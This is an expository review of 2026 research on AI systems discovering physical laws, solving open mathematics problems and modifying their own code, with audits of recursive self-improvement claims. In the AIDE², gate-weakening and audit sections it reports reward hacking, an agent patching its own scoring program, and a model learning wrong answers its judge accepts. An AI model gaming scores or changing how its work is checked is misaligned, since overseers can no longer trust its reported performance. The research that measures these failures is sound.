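Several benchmarks place a model in a simulated world where the laws of physics are different. Unlike Kepler, the model can carry out experiments. NewtonBench alters known laws in 12 areas of physics. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes NewtonBench's two scores. One is for finding the right formula, whatever the values of its constants, and the other is for predicting 5,000 new cases. As *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, a formula can be numerically accurate and still have the wrong form.

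For example, suppose that the force between two particles is e^(−r/100)/r², where r is the distance between them. Within 5 units, this differs from Newton's 1/r² by less than 5 per cent, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. At 200 units, the true force is only 14 per cent of what Newton's formula gives. A model that experiments only at short range will predict well there and be badly wrong further out.

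*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 worlds with less familiar changes, such as forces that vary over time, hidden particles and extra dimensions. In each of a fixed number of rounds, a model places particles and receives noisy records of their motion. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new trajectories. To pass, the model needs a prediction error below 0.1, on a scale where always predicting the average position scores about 1, and an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1 against a list written by experts.

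| Model | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 0.33 | 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 1% | 5% |

GPT-5.5 predicted most accurately but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. Their explanation scores are too close to rank, since each has a margin of error of 0.03. The effect of giving the models more rounds is better evidence that predicting and explaining are different abilities. After the fourth round, GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling while its explanations hardly improved, but Claude's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 settled on a type of law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. Another Claude model graded the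 explanations, which could have favoured Claude, although it scored GPT-5.5's explanations higher when there were fewer rounds.

Both models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the researchers chose starting positions at random. They often failed because they experimented too little. In one world, the force changed over time, and a model missed this because it had not measured at enough different moments.

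The instructions in DiscoverPhysics include a warning that the laws may be unfamiliar. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models neither a warning nor a task. The models had up to 100 turns to push, throw and hold balls and boxes in a simulated room and to build instruments. Fourteen of the 15 scenes had one altered law. A discovery counted only if the final report stated the whole law correctly and the model's experiments supported everything it claimed.

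GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of runs, and the other 11 models made none. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed to each other's colour every time they collided. This could happen because the balls exchange colours or because each one flips between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, and they stayed red, which is consistent with an exchange but not with flipping.

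In another scene, a force drove the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object briefly paused the force. When the ball unexpectedly started moving again, GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned test to investigate. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its plan.

GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other models is smaller than it looks. It stated the law correctly in eight of the 42 runs with altered laws. Claude Opus 5 did so in seven, but the judge decided that none of Claude's reports had adequate experimental support. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, and Yang and colleagues do not report a check by human judges.

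Failing to notice that something was odd explains only some of the misses. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene, the number of runs with a discovery rose from seven to 12, but 30 still had none. Many reports were true but incomplete. One described an attraction between the two red balls the model had tested but did not establish how the attraction varied with distance or whether it applied to other red balls, so the report had little reach beyond the tested case. Allowing more turns did not help, because GPT-6 Astra stopped after about 40 even when it had 500.

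### Unpublished calculations in physics

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the theory and the question. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. The answers were unpublished and hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could use the web and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The researchers first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

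Many of the problems are altered versions of published ones. In one, the models had to take a black hole calculation that physicists had done in five dimensions and find the result in four. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. This mistake resembles adding in base 10 when the question is in base 9. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 adapted the method correctly.

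Both of those models still solved 46 problems without web access, although many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature. Memory and method are hard to separate here, as they are in a good physicist, but memory alone could not have supplied unpublished answers. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers can't fully rule out leaks.

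An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got full marks on most of the "Discover" tasks in *PHYRD* (2026), a related test that asks models to reproduce and extend theoretical physics papers.

### Open problems in mathematics

In a March 2026 note quoted by Willison (2026), the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. That summer, OpenAI published solutions by an internal version of Astra to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. In September it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof, which Chandra and colleagues cite, shows that solutions to the equations can break down in a finite time.

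AI agents also proved what Chandra and colleagues call the "dying percolation conjecture". It concerns an infinite grid in which each link is open with probability p, independently of the others. Above a critical value of p, the open links form an infinite connected cluster. The conjecture was that no such cluster exists exactly at the critical value in any grid of two or more dimensions. Chandra and colleagues add that some people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal expertise in mathematics.

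A list of successes can mislead readers about how often a method works. As Willison noted about the ten results, OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried.

### Why a proof is easier to trust than a forecast

People can verify a proof without trusting the model that produced it or knowing how that model extrapolates. OpenAI translated its ten proofs into Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

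Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, but a computer can check any one of them in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

A model that is usually wrong can still be very useful if its answers can be checked reliably. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, then 5,000 attempts give a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success, which the check will identify. A weather model that was right once in 1,000 forecasts would be useless, because nobody could tell which forecast was right before the weather arrived. Success on open problems is therefore weak evidence that a single unchecked answer from the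 same model is correct.

It does show that models can produce sound arguments for cases nobody had solved. Random guessing would never find a long proof, so what the models learned must apply well beyond the problems they were trained on. But extrapolation is easier in mathematics in one way, because the rules of logic are the same for solved and unsolved problems, even when a new proof needs a new combination of steps or a new construction. Kepler's rule, by contrast, failed because a background condition changed.

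The results also do not show that learning to predict text is enough. Companies train these models first on text and then with reinforcement learning, and none of the results separates the contributions of the two stages. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model's training data then include the outcomes of its own actions, like those of a robot that learns from its own movements. When a checker rejects the failures, this looks rather like the guessing and criticism that Deutsch considers essential, although people usually choose the problem and supply the test.

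### Finding the problem and the theory

Chandra and colleagues describe calculation as a late stage of physics, which comes after physicists have constructed a theory, asked a good question about it, and turned the question into something they can calculate. Their 50 problems test the calculation stage. The Navier–Stokes proof also works within an existing theory, whose equations people wrote down in the nineteenth century.

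The one problem in *TheoPhysEval* that no model solved required working backwards from a curve to a differential equation that would produce it, which is closer to inferring a law from data. One failure is weak evidence, particularly because Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution depended on a loose reading of the question.

They also report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier related problem when the original is too hard. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes at least one example of such a switch. A staff member asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers. The attempt failed, but the model improved a long-standing lower bound on the share of zeros that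 obey the hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis itself, found with AI, followed in November. Anthropic says the model reached its result on the bound after some encouraging prompts, so it was not working entirely alone.

The simulated worlds offer more direct evidence about forming explanations. GPT-6 Astra's test with the two red balls shows that a model can think of two rival explanations and devise an experiment to distinguish them, without being told to look for either. But the law it found uses only colours and collisions, which were already in its description of the scene. In DiscoverPhysics, the strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, consistently failed the worlds whose laws required them to suppose that there was something they couldn't see, such as hidden particles. That result is from May 2026 and may already be out of date, because both models have since had more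 capable successors and one new version can make a large difference. On a first attempt, GPT-5.5 passed 22 per cent of the worlds, while GPT-5.4, the version before it, passed 1 per cent.

Explanations of nature also have no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Software can check that a prediction follows from a proposed law, but only observation can show whether the law is true. A model that proposes laws quickly would give experimenters more laws to test.

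## How self-modifying systems choose their changes

The Gödel machine, the best-known early design for a self-modifying program, changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Systems built since 2025 mostly rely on test scores instead.

### Proof before change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its proofs build on axioms that describe the computer, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as total expected future reward. A proof searcher generates pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof until a proof shows that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.

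If the machine leaves its code alone, the search continues and might find something better. A valid proof must therefore also show that waiting isn't worthwhile, which is why Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. His later summary, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), notes that a rewrite may even remove the proof searcher. The proof must account for this because expected utility covers everything the new code will do. The environment can be random, since the proof only concerns averages. Schmidhuber told Serious Science that machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about expected rewards in random worlds, and that a machine with the right axioms could do the same.

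Suppose the program spends much of its time sorting lists by a slow method. It could prove that a faster method gives the same lists in fewer steps, leaving more time to earn reward. Now suppose the program relies on a language model to write software and is considering a new tool for running tests. The tool's value depends on how a network with billions of parameters will respond to it, and nobody knows how to prove anything useful about that. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial.

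The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber suggests a version of Levin's universal search, which runs all possible proof-producing programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If a 100-bit program would find the proof in t steps, the search takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ × t steps, or about 10³⁰ times as long. This still counts as efficient in theory, because the factor doesn't grow with t. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow searcher has proved that the replacement helps.

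Some useful rewrites can't be proved useful, because of the limits on provability that Kurt Gödel discovered. People couldn't prove it either, but they often adopt changes on weaker evidence, which a Gödel machine can't do. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. A valid proof can also reach a false conclusion if one of its axioms is false. If the axioms included Kepler's fitted rule as a law of nature, the machine could correctly derive from them that a rewrite was useful, and be wrong about it near a heavier star.

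### Test scores instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine modifies a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run software. It changes the agent's scaffold, the code around the model that manages its tools, memory and search, but leaves the model itself unchanged. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

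The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only that one, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working offspring gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
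3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a small set of coding tasks, then more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The weights make high scorers more likely to be chosen but don't exclude the rest. An agent that solves 20 per cent of its tasks and has no offspring is about as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that solves 50 per cent and has nine. The best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would not have reached it by that route.

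After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. On the whole of Polyglot, most of which was not used for selection, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. About a third of the gain on the 50 tasks therefore seems to have been specific to those tasks.

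The changes were ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace single passages. It also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. The first removed self-improvement by having the original agent make every change, so the part of the system that makes the changes never got better. The second removed the archive, so the system always built on the latest working agent. The team also tried a version that always built on the highest-scoring agent.

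| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive mattered most, because without it one bad change made every later change harder and the system hardly improved. With the original agent making every change, the system still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the gain didn't require agents to get better at making changes. The other 11 points are evidence that they did get better. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every change. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the results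 for the reduced versions include no measure of spread.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the best agents under new conditions. The agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent selected on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0. Changing the language model also gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent's advantage over the starting agent grew to 40 points. But the Polyglot agent, selected while running on o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only about one point with each of two Claude models. This small gain suggests that most of the Polyglot improvement made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues take the results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models.

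### Changing the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on an assumption, stated by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, that an agent that gets better at the tested coding tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This is reasonable up to a point, since the agent modifies itself by editing code. But deciding what to change is a different skill from writing the change, and the benchmarks test only the writing. In their system, o1 makes most of the decision about what to change, and its instructions stay fixed.

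The assumption is much less plausible outside programming. Learning to write better poems, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program that the system can edit in full. A change can then improve how the program proposes changes without affecting how it solves tasks. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents remained fixed in the main experiments.

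The system ran five times on two tasks together. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot during training. During the runs, the reward functions had to train the robot to walk. In the final test, they had to train it to get its body as high off the ground as possible, which takes jumping.

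The median score rose from 0 to 0.71 on papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot test. When the original improver made every change, the scores were 0 and 0.21. The original Darwin Gödel Machine, with instructions written for coding, scored 0 on both. After the researchers rewrote its instructions by hand for the new tasks, it reached 0.59 and 0.35, which is not significantly worse than the hyperagents. The zeros on papers exaggerate the differences, because the starting agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format, and some of the improvement came from learning the right one.

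Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the improver itself had got better by moving it to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They let it make changes for 50 rounds without changing itself. This is a swap test, which compares an earlier and a later improver using the same starting system and the same budget.

| What they transferred from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
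|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The part that solves tasks | 0.10 |
| The improver | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is much stronger evidence of a better improver than a rise in task scores would be, and the improver had never worked on mathematics. But the starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so much of the gain may come from fixing the format. The advantage also nearly vanished in a longer test, where the improver could change itself for 200 rounds. Hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.64 and ones that started from scratch reached 0.61, but the difference was not significant. The earlier experience seems to have sped up early progress more than it raised the final score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

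### An agent that does AI research

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the method to a research agent at their company, Weco AI. The agent receives working code, a measure of the code's quality and a fixed amount of money, and edits the code to raise the measure. Hidden tests then score the code it submits, and the agent's grade is its average score over many tasks. The system, AIDE², uses an outer agent to propose rewrites of the research agent. A rewrite replaces the current version only if it earns a higher grade. The research agent never sees the hidden tests, which makes it harder to raise the grade by fitting their peculiarities.

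In one eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in training or selection. Three were of familiar kinds: programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) and research code (FML-Bench). The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, required the agents to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. None of the selection tasks involved weather or physics.

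| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| After rewrite 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| After rewrite 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Weco's engineered agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

The improvement clearly carried over to new tasks, although in all four benchmarks the agent still edits code to raise a score. On the weather task, both later agents found much the same improvement to the model's numerical methods in every run, which is striking, but this is a single task with three runs per agent. Most of the transferable gain had arrived by rewrite 47. The grade continued to rise after that, but performance clearly improved further only on the programming contests.

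Unlike the first agent, which always refines its best solution, the final agent alternates between five general strategies. It also gives the language model short summaries instead of the full history of earlier attempts. On some benchmarks this made its prompts about 50 times shorter, so it could make more attempts for the same money. Any improvement that came from these savings could disappear if both agents had unlimited budgets. But the savings can't explain all of the improvement, because the final agent also improved on FML-Bench, which limits the number of steps rather than the cost.

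Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors. A case counted as reward hacking if the program was faster in isolation but crashed, or lost more than half of its speed-up, when used in training a real network. The rate fell from 55 per cent of 38 cases for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one, compared with 39 per cent for Weco's engineered agent. Srikanth and colleagues say their measurements don't identify which rewrites caused the fall. One possible reason is that the final agent's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that solutions should be robust. Removing the reminder and measuring again would test this.

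In the main run, Weco's engineered agent proposed all the rewrites. The research agent improved but never modified itself, so the experiment resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent makes every change. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues had the agent from rewrite 47 propose the rewrites instead. Over three runs of 50 steps, it raised the average grade to 0.780, while the engineered agent raised it to 0.782 from the same starting point. The discovered agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to show that it was a better improver. Weco ran all of these tests, and the engineered agent is its own product.

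### Choosing changes by reading code

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that selects changes to itself without using test scores. ELITE reads its own code, looks for limitations and writes seven proposals. It implements each proposal in a separate copy of the current agent, then compares the seven programs to see which changes work together, overlap or conflict. It then writes a new agent that combines the compatible changes. In one case, it merged a change that let the agent read all of a command's output with another that let it see whether the command had succeeded.

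The new agent replaces the old one if it passes automatic checks, for example that the program runs and can still call its tools. These checks don't measure whether it solves more tasks. After ten rounds, Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines selected their changes using scores on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that appear in the table. None of the systems used SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot for selection. The figures are averages over three runs, except for the last row, which comes from one.

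| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, but keeping the highest-scoring copy instead of combining changes | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 27 points on SWE-bench Pro, which it used for selection, and nothing on the other two sets. Fitting to the selection tasks probably explains only part of this difference, because ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere without ever using those scores. Improvements in the scaffold probably raise scores more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other sets.

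ELITE took about five hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it didn't have to run hundreds of test tasks. It also worked with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a different starting agent, the established coding agent mini-swe-agent, raising the score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent and the scores on the other two sets by 8 and 6 points. With a third model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE did worse than the other two methods on SWE-bench Pro but better on the other sets.

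Without the simple checks, the average over the three benchmarks was 52.0 per cent, lower than the starting agent's 62.7. ELITE therefore still depends on running its programs to find out whether they work.

### Does a system need to understand itself?

A Gödel machine has an explanatory model of itself by design. Its axioms describe its own code, so it can derive what would happen if that code were different. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a system can improve without such a model, since a change can spread through the archive even if nobody knows why it helped. Its proposals are based on o1's diagnosis of why the agent failed, but nothing in the procedure checks that diagnosis, so a change survives even if the score rises for some other reason.

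The final agent in AIDE² has a rule that penalises scores far from those of the other leading solutions, which is meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. Someone who read the code might well have credited the rule with the agent's reliability. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the agent produce its performance and which are leftovers.

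Some hyperagents kept written explanations of their own results. In one run, an agent wrote that its latest version was accepting 94 per cent of papers and that its accuracy had fallen from 61 to 52 per cent. It attributed this to over-correction by an earlier change, wrote stricter criteria for rejection, and set a target of 62 to 64 per cent accuracy. This resembles how a person would look for a cause and test it. An experimenter could test whether such notes matter by replacing them with false ones and seeing whether progress slows.

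ELITE relies most heavily on predicting what a change will do, but its ability to do so is limited. Ren and colleagues afterwards tested the seven copies from the first successful round of one run. Six solved between 77 and 83 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the seventh solved 3 per cent. The combined agent solved 82 per cent, so ELITE avoided the bad change without having seen its score. Later in the same run, it accepted two changes that lowered its score. A system can read every line of its scaffold and still fail to predict how the language model will respond to a new instruction or tool.

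None of this suggests that a system needs to explain its changes to score higher on tasks like those used for selection. An explanation would be more useful for predicting whether a gain will hold under different conditions. For example, someone who knew that the Polyglot improvements mainly suited o3-mini could have predicted that the gain would nearly disappear with Claude. ELITE's better results on new benchmarks are consistent with the idea that understanding a change helps it transfer, but equally consistent with the simpler idea that ELITE had no scores to overfit. The theorems about agents that cope with many interventions don't settle the matter, because they assume an agent that has stopped learning.

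### Limits on learning under self-modification

A system that selects its changes on a limited set of tasks can also lose the guarantee that ordinary learning theory provides. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when this happens. The result depends on the capacity of the reachable family, which contains every prediction rule the system could come to use, given how it accepts changes. The paper measures this capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers.

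A system that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial of degree up to d has a VC dimension of d + 1. With degree up to 19, it can therefore fit any labels on some set of 20 cases, even labels chosen by coin toss. If the system raises the degree whenever doing so improves the fit, each change will look like an improvement. But if nothing limits the degree, the system will eventually fit whatever data it has, and its fit will be no evidence of how well it predicts new cases. The doctored law of free fall was an example of this.

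Wang and colleagues prove that the system remains able to learn, in the PAC sense, if and only if the VC dimension of the whole reachable family is finite. "Able to learn" means that some fixed number of examples is enough for any distribution of cases. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. A system that has one rule at a time always has a VC dimension of zero, but if it could switch to any rule, the VC dimension of its reachable family would be infinite.

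The theorem makes several assumptions:

- All cases are independent draws from one distribution that never changes.
- The validation cases, which the system uses to judge a change, are independent of the training cases.
- The error on any single case has an upper limit.
- Only one kind of component changes at a time, such as the learning procedure or the set of available rules. If several change together, the limit must apply to everything they could reach in combination.
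- The theorem counts examples and ignores computing time.

Wang and colleagues also propose a rule for accepting changes, which has two gates. The first requires the error on n validation cases to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest improvement worth having and ε is a margin for chance, of roughly

ε ≈ √( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The second requires every rule in the new version to belong to a family, chosen in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every rule in that family is then within ε of its true error. The old and new versions could each be off by ε, so a measured drop in error of 2ε + τ means a true drop of at least τ. The system can use the same validation cases for any number of changes, as long as nobody adjusts the family or the margins after looking at those cases.

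Current systems fall far short of this standard. If the constant omitted from the formula is 1, then with K = 10, δ = 0.05 and 200 validation tasks, ε is about 0.25. A single change would have to cut the error by more than 50 percentage points, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by 30 points over its entire run on SWE-bench, with at most 200 tasks per agent. A capacity limit of 10 is also tiny for a computer program. Limiting code length is a simple way to limit capacity, because programs of 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, have a VC dimension of at most 80,000. With K = 80,000, reducing ε to 0.025 would take about 128 million validation tasks.

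A system that exceeds the limit loses a guarantee but doesn't necessarily perform worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do well on new cases even though their capacity is far too large for such theorems, probably because their inductive biases suit the data. The gains on held-out tasks in AIDE² and ELITE show that self-modified scaffolds can also do well without the guarantee. The theorem assumes a single distribution, so it can't show that an improvement will extrapolate.

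The guarantee also requires that the system can't weaken the gates. Otherwise it might relax the limit on capacity to raise its score. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing the gates permanently, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to preserve the limit, but they don't claim to have fully solved the problem. A mild case of this problem has already occurred with AIDE². One task's hidden scoring program marked every test case as failed whenever a single one crashed, and the final agent included a patch that stopped this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired a broken test instead of exploiting it. Still, the agent changed how its own work was scored, and any increase in its score that came from the patch would not carry over to other tasks.

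## Audits of reported gains from self-modification

Luck, a quirk of the test or a patched scoring program can raise a score without making the system better at anything else. In 2026, several groups re-examined reported gains to find out how much of the improvement was real and what it was evidence for.

### Five claims about a gain

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems.

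| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better final system | The last version beats the first | Scores for both on held-out tasks with equal resources, from a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one used in development |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over the rounds | Held-out scores for the versions in between, on a fixed set of tasks |
| Repeatability | A fresh run from the same start also produces a gain | Held-out scores from at least two complete runs |
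| Better improver | A later improver makes better changes than an earlier one | A swap test |
| Compounding | The improver's gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost |

An improver that never changes can still improve a system round after round, in every run. Only a better improver or compounding gains would show that the system has become better at improving itself.

The condition about graders matters because a system can learn to produce wrong answers that its judge accepts. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which the share of answers accepted by a model's own judge rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges built on other companies' models also accepted many of the wrong answers, so new tasks and a new judge would not have been enough to reveal the problem.

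The claim that gains compound is the hardest to support. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a recursive gain as one where the new version can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than the version that produced it, or a larger improvement with the same resources. It reserves "recursive improvement" for such gains over several generations. An accelerating development score doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't separate gains in the improver from gains in the system it is improving.

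### The swap test

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 held-out tasks. An improver modifies the agent for ten rounds, also modifying itself, and raises the agent's score to 50. The modified improver then works for another ten rounds and raises the score to 65. The gain grew from 10 tasks to 15, which looks like evidence that the improver got better.

But the two improvers worked on different agents. The first ten rounds may have given the agent a tool for running tests, which would make any later change easier. The run supplies only two of the four results needed to tell:

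| | Working on the original agent (40) | Working on the later agent (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 50 | unknown |
| Later improver | unknown | 65 |

A swap test fills in the lower left cell by running the later improver on the original agent for ten rounds. If the agent again reaches 50 tasks, the later improver is no better than the earlier one at that starting point, and the extra gain came from the agent. If the agent reaches 54, the improver gain is 4 tasks. A better improver can also be mistaken for a worse one, because it may add less when the agent it works on already solves nearly every task.

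Chen and colleagues prove that if an agent's state always determines which improver works on it, more ordinary runs can't show whether the improver matters, because each state occurs with only one improver. Matching agents by score doesn't help either, because two agents can both score zero when one needs only a small fix to solve most tasks and the other needs much more.

MetaRSI, one of the systems Chen and colleagues examined, passed this test. Its developers gave the original improver and the updated one identical copies of a released system and the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. The swap test of AIDE² was inconclusive. Results can also depend on the language model. In STOP, an earlier system, the later improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

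*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also requires experimenters to freeze both improvers before the comparison, use several starting systems and independent runs, and report the uncertainty and the resources each improver actually used. They should also check that the later improver raises the score at all, because it could beat the earlier one just by lowering the score by 2 points instead of 5.

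### What 90 studies reported

To find out how often researchers supply this evidence, Chen and colleagues searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to 17 October 2026. They found 173 records, 106 of them less than seven weeks old. After reading the full texts, they kept 114 studies that had run and evaluated a system. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursively self-improving.

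Sixty per cent of the 90 reported results on tasks that had not been used to select changes, versions or settings. Only 22 per cent tested the results of two or more complete runs on tasks not used in development. Thirty-seven per cent included a comparison with another use of the same resources, such as a larger search with the original system.

The gap between claims and evidence was widest for claims about the improver. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of those. But only four compared an earlier improver with a later one using the same starting point and equal budgets. Three more used the same starting point but didn't state that the budgets were equal. Another seven compared a full run in which the improver could change with one in which it was frozen, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. This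 tests whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run, but it can't isolate the improver's effect because the two runs soon reach different agents.

Chen and colleagues apply their rule strictly and exclude the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* because it moved the part that solves tasks along with the improver. This seems harsh, since one version of the experiment moved only the improver and got almost the same gain.

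The 60 per cent figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and a human then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing its answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries, and a third reader, who didn't know which coding was the human's, agreed with the human on 174 of them. In the corrected sample, only 45 per cent of the self-described recursive studies used tasks that were not used for selection, and 14 per cent tested repeated runs. A separate coder checked all the improver comparisons, so those counts are more reliable.

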